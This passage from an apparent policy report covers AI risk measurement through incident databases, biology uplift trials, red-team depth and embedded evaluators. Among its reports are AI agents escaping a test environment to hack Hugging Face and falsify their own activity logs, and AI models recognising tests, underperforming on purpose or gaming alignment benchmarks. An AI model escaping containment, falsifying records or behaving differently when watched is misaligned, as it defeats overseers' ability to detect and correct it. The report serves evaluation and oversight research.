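The OECD monitor made the opposite error. Between 20 July and 6 September it published at least ten entries that covered or mentioned the break-in. Some also included other events or official responses, but adding up the entries would count the same attack several times. The repetition would also exaggerate growth in incidents if AI stories began to stay in the news longer.

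The entries also differ on who attacked. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) blames one agent, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) blames two models. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) refers to thousands of agents, though it also covers their takeover of a German programming site. Language models wrote these summaries from news articles, and early articles were based on less information.

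The consequences were also larger than one entry suggests. The attackers reached internal data and service credentials at Hugging Face and got into a customer's account at another company, according to OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped developing and testing its advanced models for two weeks. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an official investigation.

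Incident counts are cheap largely because nobody investigates the scale of most entries. Establishing the scale of the attack took much more work than logging it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, about as much as METR thinks it cost to build the Virology Capabilities Test. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, each so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

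Better reports would make incidents easier to investigate later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies the most useful evidence as logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent could use. It recommends that developers keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

### What only incidents can show

Despite these problems, incidents provide evidence that tests cannot, because they come from someone actually using a model under whatever safeguards were in place. Forecasting from a benchmark requires assumptions about who will use the model and how hard they will try to misuse it.

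Incidents can reveal a change in risk when a model's ability hasn't changed. In July 2025 xAI relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot Grok. Stanford HAI reports that users were soon sharing Grok's antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler, and that xAI temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Testing Grok's mathematics or programming would have given no warning of this.

Incidents can also expose dangers that nobody thought to test for. The agents in the July break-in were taking a test of individual hacking skill. METR found that the agents worked together to reach milestones that none could have reached alone, so their individual scores would have understated what the group could do.

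Incident data can also show that a risk model is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly records of harm show no such rise, the model's makers know they should review it. This check works best for common harms such as fraud, where a tenfold rise would be hard to miss even in poor data.

### What the new reporting duties will change

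Incident counts would be more useful if they drew on mandatory reports from developers instead of relying on journalists to find incidents. The EU AI Act already requires these reports from developers whose models pose systemic risk, and the Code of Practice gives its signatories two to 15 days to report, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, New York will allow 72 hours starting in January 2027, when a similar law takes effect in Illinois.

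Yearly totals depend much more on how each law defines an incident than on its reporting deadline. An AI-assisted attack that seriously damaged property without hurting anyone could count as a serious incident in the EU. In California, it would have to either meet the much higher bar for catastrophic risk, which is at least $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or involve a model deceiving its developer. No one was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would probably have to qualify as deception under California's definition. METR found that agents had falsified parts of some records of their own activity, but someone would still have to judge whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and two companies could reasonably disagree.

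The new reporting duties could also make the incident count rise when harm has not. Suppose 100 serious incidents happen every year and the public learns of 20. If a reporting law raises that to 60, the count triples while harm stays the same. The distortion ends once the reported share settles at 60 per cent, so analysts should start a new series with the first full year of reporting and keep it separate from older figures drawn from the press.

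Any jump in the public databases may be small at first, because much of what developers report will stay confidential. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined information each year, starting in 2027. Adding together the totals from different governments could count the same event more than once, since a developer may have to report it to all four. A shared identification number for each event would prevent this.

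Within a single state, the numbers may still be too small to reveal a trend. California might receive four reports one year and eight the next. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, chance would put at least eight of the 12 reports in the second year about one time in five. Near misses are more common and would give regulators more data, but California's definition of an incident requires actual harm, except in its clause on deception.

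## Human uplift studies

A human uplift study measures how much a model helps a real person, without putting the public in danger. It measures an earlier step toward harm than an incident count does.

### How researchers run one

Researchers first choose a task that resembles the harmful act but is much safer. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, chose a virus that naturally cannot replicate.

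Before any results come in, the researchers write down what will count as success and file a dated plan with a public registry. Otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes and report whichever looked best. Even if the model had no effect, about one of the 20 would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance.

Researchers then assign people at random to a group with AI or a control group without it. People who choose to use AI may be younger, more motivated or better at science, so comparing users with non-users would mix up the model's effect with those differences. Random assignment tends to spread the differences evenly between the two groups.

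The control group gets the ordinary internet, because anyone planning an attack already has search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. Uplift is what the model adds to these resources. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for this group, on both the devices and the network. Participants inevitably know whether they have a model, so the researchers instead hide each participant's group from the graders and analysts.

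Researchers report the result as a difference or a ratio:

difference = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

If 15 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 without it, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. The ratio is usually the better guide to risk, because expected damage is proportional to an attacker's chance of success.

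An uplift study captures things that a benchmark leaves out. On a benchmark, the model answers a question that an expert wrote, whereas a novice in an uplift study has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, tell a good answer from a bad one and act on it by hand. The control group also shows what people could have done without the model. A model might score 90 per cent on a test and provide no uplift, because a search engine finds the same answers. People may also get better at using a model that hasn't changed, and repeated uplift studies could detect that growth in risk, which a test of the model alone would miss.

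### The eight-week laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields, so they were novices in the laboratory but some may have known the subject. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so.

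Active Site gives these success rates, rounded to whole numbers:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus particles | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the three core tasks combined, the ratio is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

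The researchers had expected far more successes and chose the size of the trial assuming that 40.4 per cent of the AI group and 18.8 per cent of the internet group would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27 and 12 per cent. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

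Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. The model accounts for differences in people's skill and in the tasks' difficulty, so successes on the easy tasks help to estimate the effect on the hard ones. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI made success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is an 85.5 per cent chance that AI helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

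The interval is good evidence against a large effect. In mid-2025, AI probably did not make novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. But the interval does not rule out a doubling, no effect or a slight hindrance. It also describes the average novice, whereas an attacker may be unusually able or persistent.

An interval this wide makes it hard to measure growth in uplift. If a second trial were equally imprecise, its estimate would have to be roughly 3.5, about 2.4 times the first, before chance became an unlikely explanation for the rise, so a doubling of uplift between the two trials could go undetected.

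Partial progress gives more information, because many more people get partway than finish. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. For each of the four main tasks, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability that AI helped people get further. Like the steps of a simulated cyberattack, these intermediate steps can show improvement while complete successes are still rare.

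Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 per cent of the internet group. The difference is statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.025). But people chose whether to keep attending, so leaving out those who stopped loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The P value is also above the stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets for claiming a new causal effect.

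More than half of the control group learned to grow cells using only the internet, although biologists traditionally learn the skill from a mentor. As METR points out, people had disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI, and this result gives future trials a baseline.

### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when they worked entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills did longer coding tasks, most doing one each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without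 (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The bottom of that interval is just above 2.62, the top of the laboratory trial's interval. The type of work is a likely explanation for the gap. A person can copy a chatbot's correct answer into a form, but keeping cells alive also takes manual skill. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate such a skill. Better models can't explain the gap, since both studies took place in 2025 and used much the same ones, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

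On three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so participants must have asked poor questions or rejected good answers at least some of the time. A benchmark score for the model alone would overestimate what these people could achieve with it. It could also understate their improvement for a while, because novices could improve up to the model's level just by learning to use it well, while the score stayed the same.

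Weaknesses in the study make 4.16 less certain than its interval suggests. The ten people in the first group alternated between conditions by a fixed rule instead of at random. A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks online, and the researchers could not rule out that people in the control condition used AI on other websites. However, most of those answering written questions worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

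### When the agent does the whole job

Uplift can also mean doing a task faster. Nadgir and colleagues had five people make 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 published papers. Each person made five attempts with an AI agent and five without, in random order, and never worked on the same paper twice. Every paper had at least one attempt of each kind.

Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long as attempts with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because the researchers stopped any attempt that reached three hours and recorded its time as three hours. Five of the 25 attempts without the agent reached that limit, and none of the attempts with it did.

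The study had only five participants, and much of its precision comes from its crossover design, in which each person works both with and without AI. This largely cancels out differences in skill, whereas in an ordinary trial one group may happen to include faster workers. The result has a P value of 0.0018, which meets even the stricter standard of 0.005. But all five participants co-wrote the paper and knew when they had the agent, so their expectations could have affected how fast they worked. The study also didn't check whether the reproduced results were correct.

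In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, a person only started the agent, and it did the rest of the work. A benchmark predicts uplift well in that situation, because a novice and an expert would get about the same result. Uplift studies are therefore most useful where people still have to do part of the work, as in a laboratory. If agents come to control laboratory equipment, a test of the agent alone may become a good indicator there too.

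### Trials by developers

Some AI developers run their own uplift trials before releasing models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trial showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. A trial with groups that small can reliably detect only very large effects.

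Anthropic has since tested experts as well. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. *RSP Evaluations*, a second-hand summary of the card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures in the virology trial with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. No one produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophic scenario trial, no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

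On these figures, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that chance or differences between participants can move the average by about a point. The apparent improvement also depends on the baseline, since critical failures were 35 per cent lower with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, but only 23 per cent lower than with Opus 4.5.

The largest of these studies comes from Amazon. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. About 140 of them worked on biology. The researchers divided participants into three groups:

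- One group planned without AI on the first day and revised the plans with AI on the second.
- Another planned without AI and then stopped.
- The third used AI from the start.

The study could therefore measure how much AI helps people write a plan and how much it helps them improve one. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI.

Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale, in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this definition. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer met it on retesting.

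The study found no material uplift for biology, but its definition of material uplift excludes some kinds of help. A model that greatly improved new plans but did little for existing ones would not meet that definition, even though it would help an attacker starting from nothing. The grades are also predictions, because nobody carried out the plans. Graders might overrate a fluently written plan with a fatal practical flaw, or underrate a workable one that is badly written.

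### How a slow study goes stale

An uplift study measures one generation of models, so people who keep using its result as models improve are in effect assuming that uplift has stopped growing. The laboratory trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. If uplift doubled every year, the trial's estimate would have been too low by a factor of about 1.4 at publication and about 2.4 by late November 2026.

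Nobody knows how fast uplift has grown, but a new analysis of the trial's records gives some idea of what could have changed. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND examined participants' conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the work by hand.

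Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and 12 of them succeeded. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their final attempt and four more used the wrong method, which leaves 29 who could have succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, which made it look as if a lack of practical skill had stopped 44 people. But many participants had requested a range of materials that included the right ones and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory.

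The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21 per cent. Lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle, but poor choices beforehand had stopped more people. The models often gave incorrect advice about those choices.

By a rough calculation, if all 60 had made the right choices and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. Its success rate on this task would have been 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the internet group, and the ratio between the two rates would have risen from about 0.9 to 1.8. This is probably an overestimate, because people who chose badly may also have been worse at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues add a similar caveat about the 41 per cent.

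They also found that models from 2026 avoid several of the serious mistakes the 2025 models made and handle badly written questions better. This is evidence that uplift has grown, though it doesn't show by how much. Better advice can't give someone manual skill, so uplift may rise quickly until that becomes the main limit and then level off.

Anthropic now judges its models to be more helpful than the trial would suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model the same way. The trial tested models more than a year older, so the system cards don't contradict it, but its result is a poor reason to feel reassured about the models of late 2026.

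The obvious remedy is to repeat the trial. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to cover the models released in between. At the first trial's price, two a year would cost $3.8 million. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly simple. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, a tighter constraint than money.

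Even then, a company would often release a model before anyone had measured its uplift. METR accepts this where the company can tighten the safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. This approach doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. METR also urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since good filters can take months to build.

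### Problems that practitioners describe

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Many of the problems they describe affect the measured growth of uplift as well as its level.

Models can change during a study. One interviewee noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the researchers no longer had access to the earlier version. Hong and colleagues added new models as companies released them, with GPT-5 arriving on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This made the trial more realistic, but the result is an average over a changing set of models, so it is harder to say which ones it describes. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixed versions available to researchers until a study ends.

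Control groups are getting harder to maintain because anyone can open a chatbot. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, in which people who don't receive the drug probably can't get it elsewhere. Suppose the true success rates are 20 per cent with AI and 10 per cent without it, a ratio of 2. If a fifth of the control group uses AI anyway, its success rate rises to 12 per cent and the measured ratio falls to 1.7. If half of it does, the ratio falls to 1.3. If cheating became more common from one study to the next, measured uplift would fall even if true uplift stayed the same. The laboratory trial largely avoided this problem. Only four of the 76 people in its internet group reported using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

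Even if the control group follows the rules, researchers must decide what to compare a model with. Search engines now include AI answers, so a group without any AI is becoming unrealistic. Researchers could give the control group last year's models instead, but this can hide cumulative growth. If each year's models improve on the last by a factor of 1.5, every annual study will show the same 1.5-fold gain, even though the total improvement after three years is 3.4-fold. One of the interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. A study with three groups, one using the internet alone, one an older model and one the newest model, could measure both the yearly gain and the total.

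Participants may also be bad at using AI. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells or equipment might have helped a model find the problem. METR warns that trials may therefore underestimate uplift. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

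One of the practitioners said that people often confuse two questions: how much a model helps people today, and how much it will help them over the next few years, once they have had time to learn. A trial answers the first, but a developer deciding on a release wants to know the second. Giving participants more training than the four hours they got in the laboratory trial would bring a trial closer to answering the second question.

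Samples are usually small. The 16 studies that the interviewees discussed ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Each study also has to restrict the routes that participants can take, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. A real attacker can look for the easiest route, so finding no uplift on one doesn't rule it out on others. The laboratory trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which could be further obstacles or further points at which AI helps.

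Outsiders often can't judge how serious these problems are. The interviewees expected three of the 16 studies to remain unpublished, for commercial or security reasons. Developers might not report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they wrote a plan or answered multiple-choice questions.

### Whether to study novices or experts

Most of the larger biology studies have tested novices, mainly because there are so many novices. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but probably none among its few hundred thousand trained biologists. A model that made novices capable could greatly increase the number of people both willing and able to cause mass death. Novices are also easier to compare because they all start with little skill.

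The argument for studying experts is that they are likely to benefit first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Someone who lacks only one skill also needs much less help than someone who lacks them all, as CSIS's ladder illustrates. If experts do benefit first, waiting for a novice trial to show uplift means missing the period when experts are already becoming more dangerous.

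The dispute is easier to settle with numbers. In this invented example, 1,000 novices and ten experts each attempt one attack a year.

| Situation | Each novice's chance | Each expert's chance | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.01% | 2% | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| AI helps only experts | 0.01% | 4% | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| AI also helps novices | 0.2% | 4% | 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4 |

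In this example, a study of experts gives the earlier warning. It detects the first change, when risk rises by two thirds, while a study of novices detects nothing. But the study of experts detects nothing new when risk then rises almost fivefold, and novices account for most of the eventual risk.

Novice trials can also miss a large uplift when the task is very hard. In the last row, AI makes novices 20 times as likely to succeed, but a trial with 77 of them would still produce only 0.15 successes on average. Researchers therefore have to use easier tasks or count intermediate steps, and then argue that those predict success at the whole attack.

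Expert trials are difficult for other reasons. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit, that success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and that the research needs closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly from one another. A crossover design helps because each expert works both with and without AI, and so serves as their own comparison. But researchers then need two tasks of similar difficulty, and must vary which one people do with AI. Otherwise they can't separate the model's effect from the effects of practice or an easier task.

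There is little direct evidence on whether novices or experts gain more. Hong and colleagues found no sign that uplift in growing cells depended on previous biology experience. But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, so their trial could not compare the two.

Both groups are relevant to safety policies. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical training and known weapons. Its higher threshold concerns new weapons, whose development is limited by the supply of experts. Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not cross the higher threshold, but thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A trial with undergraduates would be a poor test of how much a model helps such attackers.

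To estimate risk by combining the results for the two groups, analysts also need to know how many people of each kind would try. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate expected harm for both hacking and biology. They produced illustrative figures for hacking but found the evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical threshold.

People with partial training are a good choice for the next large trial. They far outnumber leading virologists and need less help than complete beginners. They also succeed often enough for a trial of reasonable size to detect a change.

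## Red-team depth: what longer and better-informed testing finds

Red teamers look for dangerous behaviour in a model, or for weaknesses in the safeguards around it. They choose how to search and change their approach as they learn, whereas the people who run an uplift study set the task in advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists expert red teaming among the institute's methods, alongside benchmarks and uplift studies.

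Red-team depth is the effort and information that testers put into the search. It has four parts that an evaluator can count or at least describe:

- hours of work
- the testers' expertise
- the number of attempts
- access to the model, its training and the company's records

Red-team tests differ most in how much access testers get. Customers see only a model's answers, but testers may also get a version without safety filters, the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) or logs of what agents have done inside the company. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argues that testers should have deeper access than users will have. If experts can't bring out a dangerous ability with the filters off, users who face the filters probably can't either. Testers also need deep access to judge the danger from theft, because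 someone who steals the model has full access.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

The cheap alternative to a red team is a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts scored by the share that produce a bad answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 per cent. But those prompts only estimate the score on the original list, so they can't reveal a danger that the people who wrote the list never thought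 of.

### What a clean result rules out

A fixed list also has trouble with rare failures. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each prompt, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n prompts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take the largest p that would still give a clean result 5 per cent of the time as the upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

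By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.3 per cent, which allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to three in a million would take a million trials without a failure.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and it can rise a great deal without the test detecting any failures. If a model fails once in a million uses, a test of 1,000 prompts will find no failures 99.9 per cent of the time. If its successor fails 100 times as often, the same test will still find none 90 per cent of the time, so the evaluator will most likely report zero failures for both models.

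Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than the rule suggests. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The rule also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will use, but attackers have good reason to try different ones.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by measuring each prompt's chance of producing the bad behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure and calls it the elicitation probability. A prompt that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of about 0.1 per cent, though a single try would almost certainly record a refusal. Researchers can estimate the probability by running the prompt many times or, for a specific harmful text, calculate it directly from the probabilities the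 model gives to each word.

Most of the danger often comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger sample will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

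In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in prompts divides the logarithm of the worst probability by a constant. In this invented example the constant is two:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces a bad answer | How the evaluator knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
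| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

An ordinary test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no failures here. According to the forecast, though, failures are likely once the model has 100 times as much use, even if the model doesn't change.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results for much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all settings.

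Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If 72 per cent of them were off by one order at most, the rest must have been off by at least about 3.5 on average, a factor of roughly 3,000. These errors matter less than their size suggests, because most of the probabilities were tiny and a large relative error could leave both the forecast and the true value close to zero. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time in 75 per cent of cases.

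The method underestimated the worst prompt 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Overestimates are safer than underestimates for a developer deciding on a release, but they can distort a trend. In one application, Jones and colleagues found that the overestimate grew the further the method extrapolated. A developer that kept its tests the same size while its user base grew would extrapolate further each year, and could overstate how fast the danger was rising.

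The researchers forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their sample, and they drew the test prompts and the "real" prompts from the same source. They say deployed models handle billions of queries a day. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and some of the people writing those prompts will adapt to whatever the model refuses. Forecasting therefore makes up for too few test attempts much better than for testers' lack of expertise.

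### Models that recognise a test

More red-teaming attempts don't help if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls the ability to tell tests from real use and adapt behaviour accordingly "evaluation awareness". A model with this ability that can also deceive could appear harmless in every test and act differently in real use.

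Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Then:

measured failure rate = true failure rate × share of tests it doesn't recognise

If one model fails 1 per cent of the time and recognises 20 per cent of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.8 per cent. If its successor fails 2 per cent of the time and recognises 80 per cent of tests, its measured rate is 0.4 per cent. The measured rate has halved even though the model fails twice as often. The rule of three also gives too low an upper bound when a model recognises tests. If a model recognised 900 of 1,000 clean trials as tests, only the other 100 count, and the upper bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

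If models recognised tests at a constant rate, this would bias the level of the results but not the trend. The rate probably rises as models improve, other things being equal, because spotting an artificial scenario takes general knowledge and attention to detail, and better models have more of both. However, evaluators can make their tests more realistic, and a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else.

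The evidence on what models do with this knowledge has become more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute, whose report covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes strategically underperform when told to, but had no evidence that they attempted this spontaneously. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites later work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects their behaviour. This doesn't show how fast the effect is growing. To measure that, evaluators would have to give successive models the same mix of obvious and realistic tests and see whether the difference in behaviour widened.

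Training can cause a similar error without the model recognising anything. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but training may have taught the models to game the benchmarks.

Deeper access helps with both problems. Testers who can read a model's raw reasoning may find comments in it that a scenario looks artificial. Records of training and everyday work inside the company show what the model did outside safety tests. One check that takes few resources is a statistical method from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who found that it could detect naive attempts to underperform, though a more careful attempt might get past it.

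### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also depend on whether a company monitors all of its agents, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.

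In late 2026 two companies began letting outsiders work on their premises as embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders see the unpublished information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have Anthropic equipment and can use its internal tools.

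OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 16 November) names four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from the others.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
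| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against oversight in training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
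| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The computations inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything based on conversations with employees, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can tell readers so.

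NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were still disappointed with OpenAI's programme, which they say falls far short of what the company promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Its staff can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

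### Why access is not yet evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection to treating these arrangements as proof of safety. Access lets testers look, but a reader also needs to know what they looked for and how likely they were to find it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

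Cotra goes further and says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is therefore premature to talk of "auditing" company claims. If she is right, even an expert with full access can offer only a judgement, and outsiders need to see the evidence behind it.

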